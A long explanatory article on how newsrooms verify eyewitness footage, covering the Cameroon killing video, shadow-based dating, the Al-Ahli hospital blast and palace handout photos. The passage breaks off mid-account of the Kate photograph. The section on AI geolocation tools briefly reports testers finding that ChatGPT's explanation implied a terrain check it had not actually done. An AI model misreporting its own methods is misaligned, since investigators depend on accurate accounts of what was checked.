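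### How the BBC and Storyful learned to check strangers' footage

In 2005, the BBC set up a small desk to handle pictures and messages from the public. On 7 July that year, suicide bombers attacked London's transport network, and within six hours people had sent the BBC more than 1,000 photographs and about 20 video clips. Staff could reply to most senders and ask where they had been standing, what had happened just before and after, and whether they had taken the picture themselves. Someone forwarding a friend's picture soon runs out of detail when asked such questions.

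Checking eyewitness video became harder during the Arab uprisings of 2011. Protesters in Egypt, Libya and Syria posted their videos on YouTube and Facebook, where other people copied them under new titles, so the first version a journalist saw might be the tenth copy. Mark Little, a former Irish television reporter, had founded Storyful in Dublin in 2010. The company looked for newsworthy clips on social media, checked them and licensed them to news organisations. Malachy Browne worked there before he joined The New York Times. In the Reuters Institute's *New York Times' Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, he recalls that newsrooms wanted the footage but did not know how to trust it.

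The routine these desks developed starts with finding the first upload. A journalist runs still frames through a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, and searches for likely titles in the local language. Upload times can be misleading. YouTube used to date videos by Pacific time, so a clip posted in Cairo in the morning could carry the previous day's date and seem to predate the event it showed.

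The next step is to contact the uploader and ask whether they filmed the video. Full Fact (2018), a British fact-checking charity, also advises checking whether the user's other videos come from similar places, since clips from all over the world suggest somebody who copies other people's work. The journalist then asks for the original file. Alex Mahadevan notes in a 2026 guide republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that platforms compress videos and remove the metadata, which is the data a phone stores about when and where it recorded something. Anyone who filmed an event will probably also have pictures from a few minutes earlier or later. Metadata can be wrong or edited, so the original file supports the uploader's claim but doesn't prove it.

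The journalist still has to establish the date and place separately. Geolocation means finding where someone took an image by matching what it shows to maps, satellite images or other pictures. Chronolocation means using shadows, weather, vegetation or construction to find when they took it. Broadcasters with foreign-language services could also ask colleagues whether the voices in a clip had the right accent for the town.

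The BBC skipped the first step in May 2012 and was embarrassed. Its website illustrated a report on a massacre at Houla, in Syria, with a photograph that activists had circulated. The photographer Marco Di Lauro recognised it as his own, taken in Iraq in 2003. The BBC's caption had warned that it could not verify the picture independently, but this did not correct the impression the picture gave. The photograph was nine years old, so a search for earlier copies might well have found it.

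### "Syrian hero boy"

In November 2014, millions of people watched a staged video in which a boy appears to be shot, then gets up and leads a girl out from behind a burned car. Lars Klevberg, a Norwegian director, told the BBC at the end of the week that he had filmed it in Malta that May with professional actors. By Saturday it had more than six million views, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

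Arab News' *'Hero boy' video promoted by Syria's Shaam Network a 'sham'* describes how the video spread. The film-makers' first upload drew little attention, so they posted it again with the word "hero" in the title, and Shaam Network, a Syrian opposition channel, shared it. Viewers then saw it from a source that had published a lot of genuine footage of the war.

GlobalPost, an American news site, ran the video with heavy caveats, as it admitted in an article now on the website of The World (2016). A writer for Human Rights Watch (2014) had believed it too. The source was unclear, but the scene seemed to fit the cruelty and courage that Syrians experienced every day. As with the Killian memos, this fit was weak evidence, because anyone staging a scene will choose a plausible one.

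A source check would have given an editor much more information. The first upload came from a film crew, and anyone vouching for it would have had to name a street in Syria, identify the children and supply the original file. Klevberg might have lied, because he wanted to see how the media would respond. But any street he named would have had to match a film location in Malta, and an editor could have checked the match with a satellite image.

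The hoax also hurt people with genuine footage. Aboud Dandachi, who had fled Homs, pointed out that a phone video is sometimes the only record of an atrocity. Eliot Higgins, the British founder of the open-source investigation group Bellingcat, told GlobalPost that the film-makers had only created more distrust of videos from war zones.

### A killing and a denial

The video from Cameroon appeared on social media on 10 July 2018. In it, soldiers accuse two women of belonging to Boko Haram, the Islamist armed group, and march them down a dirt road with two small children, one of them tied to her mother's back. They blindfold the captives and fire 22 shots.

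The next day Issa Tchiroma Bakary, the communications minister, called the video a "horrible forgery" and "fake news", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Cameroon to probe 'army atrocities' video* (2018). He announced in the same statement that President Paul Biya had ordered an inquiry. The government said the scene was in Mali and that its soldiers in the far north did not wear such uniforms or carry such rifles. Investigators could check each of these claims, which would not have been possible with a bare denial.

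Amnesty International began checking the video within two days. Its analysts reported in *Cameroon* (2018) that the vegetation, rocks and terraced fields looked like those of Mayo Tsanaga, an area in Cameroon's Far North region. The minister had taken the soldiers' mixed clothing as a sign that the video was fake, but Amnesty had already verified other videos in which Cameroonian soldiers in the region wore flip-flops, T-shirts and two patterns of camouflage together. It concluded that the killers were very probably Cameroonian soldiers, but it could not say when or exactly where the killings took place.

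BBC Africa Eye, a new investigative unit, took up those questions with a group of volunteers. One volunteer, Benjamin Strick, a web developer who analysed satellite images in his spare time, told Poynter (2018) that the work took three months. The team talked on WhatsApp, Slack and closed Twitter groups. Daniel Adamson, the series producer, said in *How to get started with open-source investigations* (Journalism.co.uk) that this never became confusing because they organised everything around where the killing happened, when, and who was responsible. The BBC published the results on 24 September as a film, *Anatomy of a Killing*, and as a Twitter thread that set out the evidence step by step.

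### Matching the ridge line

A mountain range with a distinctive outline is visible behind the soldiers early in the video. A ridge line can identify both a place and the direction of the camera, because hills change very little in a few years and look different from each side. The investigators looked for the same outline in Google Earth, which lets a user tilt the satellite map to show the hills as they would look from the ground.

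Northern Cameroon has a lot of hills, so the search went slowly until a Cameroonian source suggested looking near Zelevet, a small town by the Nigerian border. The ridge there matched the one in the video. The team then slowed the video down and compared nearer objects with satellite images. The positions of the track, the buildings and individual trees matched a stretch of dirt road outside the village of Krawa Mafa.

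The nearer objects were important because a distant ridge looks much the same from many places in the valley below. A camera would have to be within a small area to show that ridge behind those buildings, with the track running between them at the right angle. This arrangement ruled out Mali and confirmed Amnesty's broader estimate.

The tip saved a lot of searching, but the conclusion didn't depend on trusting the source. If the source had been mistaken or had wanted to mislead the BBC, the ridge would not have matched. Readers could also make the comparison themselves in Google Earth.

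### Narrowing the date

Satellite images of the same spot on different days also helped date the video. One building in the video has walls around it that are missing from an image from November 2014, so the killing happened after that. Another structure in the video had disappeared by February 2016, so the killing happened before then. A footpath in the video appears in satellite images only during the hot dry season, from January to April. That left the first four months of 2015 or the first few weeks of 2016.

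The team used the soldiers' shadows to narrow the date to between 20 March and 5 April 2015. They did this with SunCalc, a free website that gives the sun's position for any place and time. The calculation behind it is short enough to follow with an example.

### What a shadow can show

Imagine a person 1.8 metres tall who casts a shadow 2.4 metres long on flat ground. The sun's altitude, written *a*, is its angle above the horizon:

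tan a = height / shadow length = 1.8 / 2.4 = 0.75, so a ≈ 36.9°

The sun's altitude depends on the latitude, the date and the time of day:

sin a = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

Declination is the latitude where the sun is directly overhead. It changes with the date, from 0 degrees at an equinox to 23.4 degrees north or south at a solstice. The hour angle is how far the Earth has turned since solar noon, when the sun is highest, or has still to turn before it. It changes by 15 degrees an hour.

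Krawa Mafa is at about 11 degrees north. At an equinox the sine of the declination is zero and its cosine is 1, so the first term is zero and the equation becomes 0.6 = 0.982 × cos(hour angle). The hour angle is therefore about 52.3 degrees, or 3 hours and 29 minutes from solar noon.

The shadow's length fits one time before noon and one after, and its direction shows which is right. In the morning the sun is in the east, so the shadow points west, and in the afternoon it points east. Near Zelevet in late March, solar noon comes roughly 12 minutes after twelve by the clock, so the two possible times are about 8:43 and 15:41.

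Nobody can measure a soldier in a compressed phone video to the centimetre. The table shows how fairly modest errors affect the same example.

| Person's height | Shadow | Sun's altitude | Time from solar noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m | 2.4 m | 36.9° | 3 h 29 min |
| 1.8 m | 2.2 m | 39.3° | 3 h 19 min |
| 1.8 m | 2.6 m | 34.7° | 3 h 38 min |
| 1.9 m | 2.2 m | 40.8° | 3 h 13 min |
| 1.7 m | 2.6 m | 33.2° | 3 h 44 min |

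If the height could be wrong by 10 centimetres and the shadow by 20, the window for the time of filming is about half an hour wide. Sloping ground adds to the error. If the track slopes down by 5 degrees in the direction of the shadow, the shadow is longer than it would be on level ground, and the sun's true altitude is about 40 degrees instead of 36.9. Ignoring the slope would make the estimated time wrong by about 13 minutes.

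The example assumes that the date is known, whereas the BBC needed to find it. For that, investigators also need the sun's bearing, its compass direction measured clockwise from north, which is exactly opposite the direction of the shadow. A second formula then gives the declination:

sin(declination) = sin(latitude) × sin a + cos(latitude) × cos a × cos(bearing)

If the sun is 36.9 degrees above the horizon at a bearing of 98.4 degrees, slightly south of east, its declination is zero, so the date is an equinox. Here the shadow's direction matters more than its length. A 2-degree error in the bearing changes the declination by about 1.6 degrees. Near an equinox the declination changes by about 0.4 degrees a day, so the date would be wrong by about four days. In this example, a 16-day range like the BBC's would allow for an error of about 4 degrees either way, which seems realistic for shadows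 on a rough track.

The season also affects the precision. Near a solstice the sun's declination hardly changes from day to day, so the same 2-degree error would leave any date within about three weeks of the solstice possible.

SunCalc could not have dated the video from shadows alone, even with perfect measurements, because the sun passes through each declination twice a year, once on its way north and once on its way south. A shadow from between 20 March and 5 April would look almost the same between about 7 and 23 September, and the same in any other year. The footpath ruled out September, and the walls and the vanished structure established the year.

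Investigators who know roughly when a video was filmed can also use shadows to work out where. Citizen Evidence Lab's *How to Crack Complex Geolocation Challenges* (2021) describes how Amnesty's digital investigators did this with videos of a massacre near Mahbere Dego, in northern Ethiopia. The later videos had no shadows because it was dusk, so the earlier ones came from the late afternoon, when shadows there ran roughly from south-west to north-east. From this, the team worked out which way the cliff in the videos faced. They examined every escarpment in the area that fitted and found a likely spot, but Google Earth's model of the terrain was too rough for them to be sure.

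### Rifles, uniforms and names

The minister had said the rifles were wrong for the Cameroonian army. According to the Columbia Journalism Review (2018), the BBC identified one as a Zastava M21, a Serbian rifle that is rare in the region but that some Cameroonian units carry. Amnesty had called the same weapon a Galil, an Israeli design that looks similar. Both models pointed to the Cameroonian army, so the disagreement didn't affect the conclusion, but it shows that recognising a weapon in a blurred video is less certain than matching a row of buildings.

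The team found Facebook photographs of soldiers in the area wearing the same camouflage as the men in the video. An old Channel 4 News report from the region also showed the camouflage, and showed soldiers using a compound less than a kilometre from the scene as a combat outpost. The minister had argued that real soldiers on operations would have worn helmets and body armour, but soldiers this close to their base might well have left them behind.

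In the video, the person filming introduces one man as "Cobra", a private, and another as "Tchotcho", a master corporal. This helped the team search Facebook for matching soldiers. They compared the results with a list of suspects that the government had released by then. BBC News' *Cameroon soldiers jailed for killing women and children* reports that the team identified three of the men who fired.

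The evidence for the men's names is weaker than the evidence for the location because it relied partly on the government's list of arrested men. If the government had arrested the wrong men, the BBC could have repeated the mistake. The nicknames and the faces in the video were some protection against this, but readers could not check them as easily as they could check the ridge.

### The government's reversal and the trial

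The government changed its position before the BBC published anything. News24 reported in *Cameroon opens probe after 'abuse' video in conflict region* that the authorities announced the arrest of seven soldiers on 10 August 2018, a month after the minister's denial. The Columbia Journalism Review is therefore right that the BBC film did not cause the reversal. Amnesty's early analysis and the attention the video had already received may have contributed, but nobody outside the government can say how much. The minister later acknowledged in an interview that Cameroonian soldiers had carried out the killings, according to an update on the page for the film, BBC News' *Cameroon*.

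The trial began before a military court in Yaoundé in August 2019, behind closed doors. The court convicted five men a year later and sentenced them on 21 September 2020. Three of them, the gunmen the BBC had identified, received ten years for murder. Stopblablacam's *Zeleved summary execution* (2020) names them as Cyriaque Bityala, Jean Baptiste Tchanga Chiengang and Barnabas Donossou Gorvo. A captain, Étienne Fabassou, received ten years for complicity, and the private who had shot the video received two. The court acquitted two soldiers who had watched.

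The verdict agrees with the BBC's account but may not confirm it independently. The judges published no reasons, although courts elsewhere have explained how they treat open-source evidence. A lawyer who had read the case file told Human Rights Watch (2020) that he had "no idea" what had guided them. They may have relied on confessions, on the video itself or on the BBC's work. The evidence for the location and date is much stronger, because anyone can still repeat the comparison with the satellite images.

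### Whether a forger could pass the same checks

In 2018, faking this video would have meant staging a killing on the real road or building a moving digital copy of it. A forger with current tools could start from photographs of the place, and someone has since circulated a fake video that matched a real prison. Forgers have the same access to satellite images and SunCalc as journalists, so a careful forger can test a fake against them before releasing it.

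The Cameroon video would still have been hard to forge. A forger would have had to match the ridge as seen from a particular spot on the road, include walls built after November 2014, and leave out anything added later. The shadows and the footpath would have had to fit the same season. The forger would also have had to guess which of the many details in the frame an investigator would check. This protection is weaker for a famous square that thousands of people have photographed than for a track outside Krawa Mafa.

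Matching the setting of a video to a real place also doesn't prove that the event happened there. In Cameroon, the identification of the soldiers, the minister's admission and the convictions confirmed that it did. Newsrooms have no comparable evidence for most war clips, so they have to go back to the person who filmed the clip or find other witnesses.

Giancarlo Fiorella of Bellingcat told a security conference in November 2025 that reverse image search, geolocation and chronolocation still work, but that generated material has made them take more work. According to the conference briefing, he said in *Approaching Visual Investigations in the Age of AI Manipulation* (Fiorella, 2025) that investigators increasingly spend time on clips they can neither confirm nor disprove. His rule is that such clips should not count as evidence. The rule is sound, but it means investigators will set aside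 some genuine records of crimes.

Even genuine videos can miss important evidence. Strick, who now teaches these methods, uses an example in which one camera shows a person holding a gun and another shows a gunshot victim on the ground. In *OSINT Field Notes #14* (Strick, 2026), he places both cameras on a plan of the street and finds an area that neither covers. Somebody else could have fired from there.

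### AI models as geolocation aids

Finding the valley took the Cameroon team much longer than confirming it, and investigators now use AI models mainly to shorten that search. A model analyses a photograph, often searches the web, and suggests where it was taken. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic wrote that its models were approaching superhuman ability at this, based on a comparison with players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess the location of street-level pictures.

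Bellingcat tested the claim on 52 photographs that nobody had published online, so the models could not find the pictures themselves on the web (Postma and Ramalho, 2026, *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations*). Each model had to give a single set of coordinates. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The leading models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 kilometres of the right spot, and several models placed at least 10 within one kilometre.

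A circle with a radius of 25 kilometres covers almost 2,000 square kilometres. Narrowing the search to an area that size helps someone looking for a ridge line, but it can't show which of two neighbouring buildings a shell hit. In GeoGuessr's own scoring, a guess 5 kilometres from the target earns almost as much as one 500 metres away, so Postma and Ramalho added a logarithmic score that gives equal credit for cutting an error from 5 kilometres to 500 metres and from 500 kilometres to 50. They found that no model came close to pinpointing every picture, so a person still has to confirm the exact spot.

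AI models have improved at geolocation quickly but unevenly. In Bellingcat's first tests, in June 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* found that by August Google's AI Mode had taken the lead and GPT-5 did worse than the OpenAI model it replaced. Only AI Mode recognised a beach at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Several other models chose Scheveningen, a Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel on its pier, and two versions of GPT-5 chose France. An investigator who relies on one model needs to test it again whenever the company updates it.

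A smaller test suggests that the errors can be hard to predict. The fact-checking desk of the Chinese news site The Paper gave six tools ten photographs from ten countries, as described in 澎湃新闻's *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类* (2026). ChatGPT's median error was 0.39 kilometres, against 151 for the best class of GeoGuessr players. But Gemini placed a picture of a Los Angeles street in Japan, although it included a bus-stop sign and the staff had rated it the easiest of the ten. The ranking of the tools means little, because the test used only ten pictures with one attempt at each. Still, the Los Angeles mistake suggests that a scene people find easy may not be easy for a model.

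The same testers noticed a problem with the models' explanations. According to ChatGPT's later output, it had not actually used Google Earth to match the terrain in three dimensions. The testers also found that once a model has picked the wrong place, web searches can easily turn up more material that seems to support that choice. In 2025 tests described by the Columbia Journalism Review, models that got the location wrong often also got the date and the photographer wrong. An investigator who asks one model for the place and then the date does not have two independent pieces of evidence.

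Strick recently gave three chatbots his own photograph of a coffee window in Kyiv. The café's name was on the sign, but searching for it in Google Maps led him to a different branch. All three chatbots chose the correct street. He had not wanted to take their answers on trust. A reporter can check a suggestion like this much as the BBC checked the tip about Zelevet, by opening the map and seeing whether the buildings match.

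The New York Times has applied the same division of labour to satellite images. Early in the war in Gaza, it used an AI model to look for bomb craters in areas that Israel had told civilians were safe. The model found more than 500 that were consistent with 2,000-pound bombs. Browne says a reporter then checked each one to make sure it was not an old crater or a water tower.

Bellingcat and The Paper both used genuine photographs, so their results do not show how the models handle fakes. A model asked to locate a generated picture of a Kyiv street may well suggest a real street in Kyiv that resembles it. The reporter then has to compare the windows, kerbs and trees with pictures of that street, and a mismatch may be the first sign that the picture is fake.

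## The Al-Ahli hospital explosion of 2023: one set of videos, several conclusions

The Cameroon team had three months to analyse footage filmed in daylight, with a distinctive ridge line in view. In October 2023, newsrooms applied similar methods within days to a handful of night-time videos of an explosion at a hospital in Gaza. The main videos were genuine, and investigators could establish their time and location. The investigators still disagreed about what the videos showed, and several had to withdraw part of what they had published.

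### The first headlines

At 6:59 p.m. on 17 October, ten days after the Hamas-led attack on Israel, something exploded in the grounds of Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City, where displaced families were sheltering. Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas-run government, blamed an Israeli air strike. It first put the death toll at 500, then at 471. US intelligence later estimated 100 to 300.

Nieman Lab's *The New York Times offers a limited mea culpa* (2023) reconstructs the Times's home page from archived copies. About two hours after the explosion, the headline was "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinian Officials Say". Almost two hours later, editors removed the word "Israeli" and added Israel's claim that a Palestinian rocket had misfired. Half an hour after that, they changed "strike" to "blast".

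Every version named its source. In an editors' note on 23 October, the Times accepted that this had not been enough, because the early coverage "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and did not make clear that the paper could not yet verify them. Readers can learn from an attribution who made a claim, but not whether anyone has checked it. A headline about a deadly explosion, with the accusation underneath, would have given readers the same information but put what the paper knew first.

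Kennedy (2023) reports in *NYT journalists who pushed back on that botched hospital headline were overruled* that Vanity Fair obtained internal New York Times messages in which an international editor and a junior reporter in Israel suggested hedging, and that senior editors appear to have dismissed the idea. Yvonne Miller's doubts at CBS had met much the same response.

Other newsrooms made similar mistakes. Connecticut Public's *News outlets backtrack on Gaza blast* (2023) notes that Reuters' first dispatch called the explosion an Israeli air strike, citing Gaza officials. BBC correspondent Jon Donnison said on air that it was "hard to see what else this could be", given the size of the explosion. Ynet reported that the BBC published a correction two days later, accepting that it was "wrong to speculate in this way" but adding that Donnison had never reported an Israeli strike as fact.

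Foreign reporters could not get into Gaza, so newsrooms depended on two warring parties with poor records of accuracy. A Hamas spokesman had just denied that its fighters killed civilians at a music festival. Israel's army had at first denied that one of its soldiers shot the journalist Shireen Abu Akleh in 2022, and later said one probably had.

### One camera cannot measure distance

Israel said that a rocket from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza, had failed in flight and fallen on the hospital. Islamic Jihad denied this. Israel's evidence included a radar map, a recording of an intercepted phone call and a clip from an Al Jazeera live broadcast. In the clip, a light climbs into the dark sky, changes course and bursts. Seconds later there is a large explosion on the ground. An Israeli military spokesman held up a still from the clip on CNN and called it "the rocket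 that fell into the hospital".

The Associated Press's analysis, published on 21 October, drew on more than a dozen videos but relied heavily on this clip. It concluded that a rocket from Gaza had broken up in the air and that part of it had most likely hit the hospital. Half a dozen outside experts agreed. CNN had also concluded that the clip seemed to show an errant rocket, probably from Gaza.

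A single camera shows the direction of a light but not how far away it is, and at night nothing near the light gives a sense of scale. With a second camera elsewhere, an investigator can draw a line from each camera towards the light at the same instant and locate the light where the lines cross. Within hours of the Associated Press report, an analyst on X pointed to a livestream from Bat Yam, an Israeli beach town about 60 kilometres from the hospital. The livestream showed that the light had been much farther from the hospital than it looked.

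*A Close Look at Some Key Evidence in the Gaza Hospital Blast* (Toler, Willis and colleagues, 2023), published by The New York Times, synchronised the clip with five other videos. It traced the projectile to a launch point in Israel, near the town of Nahal Oz, and placed the burst at least two miles from the hospital. Two days later, The Washington Post's *A barrage and a midair explosion* (2023) placed the burst about three and a half miles away. Five experts told the Post that the projectile was probably an interceptor from Iron Dome, Israel's system for shooting down rockets, but Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, thought the footage showed a rocket breaking up. Israel said it had made no interceptions around that time.

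The analyses differ on how far the burst was from the hospital, but at either distance, the burst could not have caused the explosion. The Washington Post timed the hospital explosion at seven seconds after the burst. To cover two miles in that time, a fragment would have had to average about 460 metres a second, well above the speed of sound. To cover three and a half miles, it would have had to average about 800.

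### The crater, the sound and the fire

Ruling out one projectile did not show what had hit the hospital. Israel had said there was no crater, but Bellingcat's *Identifying Possible Crater from Gaza Hospital Blast* (2023), a preliminary analysis, located an apparent crater the next day. Human Rights Watch (2023) later used photographs to measure it at about 90 by 60 centimetres, and 30 to 40 centimetres deep. Marc Garlasco, a former UN war crimes investigator, said that even the smallest guided bomb Israel uses leaves a crater three metres wide. Israel was wrong to say there was no crater, but the crater's small size supported its argument that it had not dropped a large bomb.

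An artillery shell can leave a hole of about that size. Israel was firing artillery into Gaza, and an illumination shell had hit the same hospital three days earlier. But experts told the Post that a shell would not have caused the large fireball in the videos.

Investigators also disagreed about the direction the projectile came from. DW's *Gaza hospital blast* (2023) describes an analysis by Forensic Architecture, a research agency at the University of London, which the British programme Channel 4 News broadcast on 20 October. The agency read the marks around the crater as pointing to the north-east, away from the launch site Israel had identified in the south-west. Human Rights Watch thought the same marks showed a projectile coming down steeply, and the Post's experts could not agree on what the marks meant.

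For the same broadcast, Earshot, a group that analyses recordings, studied the whistle before the explosion and concluded that the projectile had come from the east. Its method uses the Doppler effect, the change in pitch as a source of sound moves towards or away from a listener:

heard pitch = emitted pitch × c / (c − v)

Here c is the speed of sound, about 340 metres a second, and v is the speed at which the object is approaching the microphone. At 100 metres a second, the pitch is about 1.4 times the original, and at 200 it is about 2.4 times. One microphone can therefore indicate how fast the object is approaching, but many different paths can produce the same speeds. Tilman Wagner, DW's specialist, said that Earshot could narrow the direction only to a limited extent. An audio expert who advised the Post took the rising pitch as a sign of acceleration, which could mean a failed rocket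 was falling. But a projectile curving towards the microphone would also produce a rising pitch.

Most analysts attributed the fireball to unspent rocket fuel. The Post found that a rocket barrage from a site south-west of the hospital began 44 seconds before the explosion. The launches lasted 14 seconds, so the last rockets had 30 seconds to reach the hospital. One missile expert put the normal flight time at 25 to 45 seconds. The timing was therefore possible, but no video shows any of those rockets failing.

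Forensic Architecture's *Israeli Disinformation*, from February 2024, challenges the fuel explanation. The agency tracked all 17 visible rockets in the barrage and found that each stopped glowing about four kilometres west of the hospital. An unnamed rocket specialist said this meant they had used up their fuel. If that is right, leftover fuel from those rockets did not cause the fire. The finding doesn't rule out a rocket that the cameras missed, or a warhead that set fire to something already in the car park. Human Rights Watch thought that burning propellant had ignited other flammable material there, and noted a gas cylinder in one of the cars.

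The medical evidence doesn't settle this either. A nurse at al-Shifa, the hospital that received the wounded, told Human Rights Watch that most had second- or third-degree burns. Ghassan Abu-Sittah, a surgeon who was operating at Al-Ahli that night, told Forensic Architecture that fragments had caused most of the injuries he saw. Each treated only some of the victims, so both could be right.

| Analysis | Main evidence | Likely cause | What it withdrew or left open |
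|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, 21 October 2023 | Al Jazeera clip, two videos from Israel | Stray rocket from Gaza | Withdrew the clip in November |
| CNN, October 2023 | Al Jazeera clip, other videos, site images | Malfunctioning rocket | Withdrew the clip's link to the explosion |
| Channel 4 News, 20 October 2023 | Sound, crater photographs | Projectile from the east or north-east | Called its findings preliminary |
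| Toler and colleagues, 24 October 2023 | Six synchronised videos | None given; a failed Palestinian rocket "remains plausible" | Who was responsible |
| The Washington Post, 26 October 2023 | Full video of the barrage, site images | Probably a rocket | Whether it came from somewhere else |
| Human Rights Watch, 26 November 2023 | Crater, sound, five witnesses | Apparent rocket of a type Palestinian groups use | Who fired it |
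| Forensic Architecture, February 2024 | Rocket paths from paired cameras | "Inconclusive" | Its October work had pointed towards the Israeli side |

### Why agreement counted for less than it seemed

By 23 October, the Associated Press, CNN, Israel and the United States all blamed a rocket from Gaza. All four had used the Al Jazeera clip, which US officials later described as one of four videos behind the US assessment, so their conclusions were not four separate findings. When the Bat Yam footage undermined the clip, it weakened all four conclusions. The Associated Press said it had reached its conclusion independently of the intelligence agencies. It had done its own analysis, but its evidence was much less independent, and likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the evidence is independent.

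The outlets also used some of the same experts. Before Bronk appeared in the Post, he had said in The Times' *Who bombed the hospital in Gaza?* (2023) that he did not think the explosion was an Israeli air strike, and had suggested a failed rocket in BBC News' *Gaza hospital* (2023). The six experts who advised the Associated Press were interpreting the same ambiguous light, so they did not provide six independent checks on where the projectile came from. One of them said that the light "obviously" showed a rocket failing in flight.

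The corrected reading also spread through shared material. *Revisiting a key video used to assess the Gaza hospital blast*, by Xiong, Melwani and colleagues, credits two researchers on X with first tracing the launch to Israel, before CNN, the Times and the Post. The newsrooms' later analyses used many of the same videos, so their agreement mainly showed that none of them had made a geometric error. The finding was strong because the cameras were independent. Al Jazeera, an Israeli television station and a beach livestream had recorded the same light from different sides, so a single owner's error or deception could not have affected all the recordings.

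### What a copied video can lose

Sharing footage can also spread defects in the copies. Malachy Browne of The New York Times says in the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* that investigators needed the original files, because copies can have a different frame rate and so miss a detonation. A flash lasting a thirtieth of a second fills roughly one frame of video at 30 frames a second, so if a website discards every second frame, the flash has about an even chance of disappearing. If it does, every newsroom that downloads this copy will miss it, and their agreement will look like confirmation that there was no flash.

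A copy can also simply be shorter than the original. Israel's Channel 12 had broadcast only a few seconds of the rocket barrage, but the Post obtained 94 seconds from the station and could therefore time the launches from first to last.

The published timings of the Al Jazeera clip also differ. The Associated Press reported about three seconds between the burst and the hospital explosion, the Post seven, and Forensic Architecture eight. Nobody has shown that copying caused the difference. Investigators could resolve it by publishing which file they used and which frames they counted from.

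### Hedging the right step

The Associated Press warned in its first report that there was no definitive proof linking the rocket's break-up to the explosion. But it stated without qualification that the rocket had come from Palestinian territory, and that claim proved false. An editor reviewing such an analysis needs to ask how certain each step is, including the ones that seem obvious.

In November, Biesecker's *New AP analysis of last month's deadly Gaza hospital explosion* withdrew the clip and explained why. The agency still considered a stray rocket the most likely cause, because of the other videos of the barrage, the limited damage and the militants' own announcements of rocket fire. That was reasonable, but losing a key piece of evidence should have made the agency less confident. Suppose the remaining evidence gave odds of 4 to 1 for a stray rocket, and the clip had multiplied them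 by 5. The agency's confidence would have fallen from about 95% to 80%, a drop that the phrase "most likely" doesn't show.

Human Rights Watch was clearer because it gave each claim its own level of confidence. It called a large air-dropped bomb "highly unlikely", described the munition as an "apparent" rocket, and said that only further investigation could show who had launched it. BBC Verify's *Synced videos show moment of Al-Ahli hospital blast* said there was too little visual evidence to connect the burst in the sky with the explosion on the ground.

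Governments were less open about changing their minds. After CNN's second analysis, Israel's military said it had never presented the clip as "definite proof", despite its spokesman's appearance on CNN. The US intelligence director's office told the Times only that it interpreted the video differently. Pompilio and Wittes (2023) found in *Governments and International Organizations Leave the Record Uncorrected* that the UN secretary-general and the World Health Organization, among others, had also not revised early statements that assumed an attack.

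Forensic Architecture's title accuses Israel of disinformation, which normally implies intent. The agency's analysis shows that Israel misidentified the projectile but not that its officials knew of the error. The Associated Press and its experts had made the same mistake with no apparent motive to deceive.

### Whether open disagreement helped

Browne called the episode "disappointing" because newsrooms had looked at the same material and reached different conclusions. The Columbia Journalism Review asks how readers who had come to expect indisputable results were supposed to make sense of the disagreement. Jack Sapoch of Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, told the magazine that such disputes make the field look partisan, because people find they can examine the same evidence and reach different answers.

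Andrea Richardson, a war crimes investigator who advised the Associated Press on both analyses, defended the process, saying that investigators show their evidence so that others can contribute and that assessments change as new evidence appears. The Al Jazeera clip supports her point. Outsiders found the error quickly because the footage was public and they could see from the published reasoning what to test. Nobody outside the governments concerned could run such checks on Israel's unpublished radar data or the intercepted calls that US officials cited. Earshot questioned even the call that Israel did release, saying that someone had edited together two separately recorded voices and that the recording was therefore not credible evidence.

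But public argument corrects errors only if publishers act on it. The Bat Yam footage was circulating on 21 October, and the Associated Press did not publish its new analysis until November. In the meantime, anyone who read only the first report would have believed that a video showed the rocket failing. The Associated Press could have added a dated note to the top of that report in minutes, saying that new footage had cast doubt on the clip, without reaching a new conclusion.

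Further analysis of the videos was also unlikely to settle who was responsible, because the most useful evidence was physical. A photograph from that night shows Gaza's police explosives unit working at the crater, and a witness told Human Rights Watch that interior ministry employees took all the shrapnel. One Hamas official promised to show the remains to the world. Another said that the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water", although substantial parts of a munition usually survive. US intelligence argued that militants would almost certainly have displayed Israeli fragments if they had any. Their failure to do so counts against Hamas's account, but it is indirect evidence and cannot identify the weapon. In November 2023, Hamas told Human Rights Watch that its preliminary information pointed "definitively" to Israel and that it would provide the evidence as soon as possible. Airwars,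 which records civilian deaths in war, notes that most investigations favoured a Palestinian rocket as the cause. In October 2025 it still classed the incident as contested, because nobody had produced any fragments.

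## Photographs issued by palaces and presidents: the Princess of Wales and Nicolás Maduro

At Al-Ahli, one of the parties controlled the best evidence and never released it. Palaces, armies and presidents also decide who may bring a camera in, but they usually release something. Journalists use the term "handout" for a picture that an institution supplies of itself or its own work.

Newsrooms have long accepted handout photographs with little checking, and most of the time this was reasonable. Only the issuing office could photograph a royal family at home or a prisoner on a warship. Picture desks dealt with these press offices regularly, and an office that faked a picture risked embarrassment and losing easy access to front pages. Critics worried more about propaganda than forgery. Reading the Pictures (2025), a site that analyses news photography, complained that when Kristi Noem visited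 a prison in El Salvador as US homeland security secretary, most outlets used official shots and passed over pictures that revealed the staging.

An editor can tell from the route a handout took that it came from the palace, but not what changes someone there may have made before sending it.

### The Mother's Day photograph

Catherine, Princess of Wales, had abdominal surgery in January 2024 and then stayed out of sight while speculation about her health grew. On 10 March, Mother's Day in Britain, Kensington Palace released a photograph of her with her three children and said that Prince William had taken it. Melley and Lawless, writing for the Associated Press, described the release as an attempt to calm the speculation. Several agencies sent the photograph to their clients.

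People soon noticed inconsistencies in the photograph. Princess Charlotte's left hand didn't line up with the sleeve of her sweater, according to the Associated Press report in the Stamford Advocate (2024), and others pointed to a break in the zip of her mother's jacket. Agence France-Presse (AFP) and other big agencies asked the palace for the original. Phil Chetwynd, AFP's global news director, said in an interview quoted by the NZ Herald that they got no reply.

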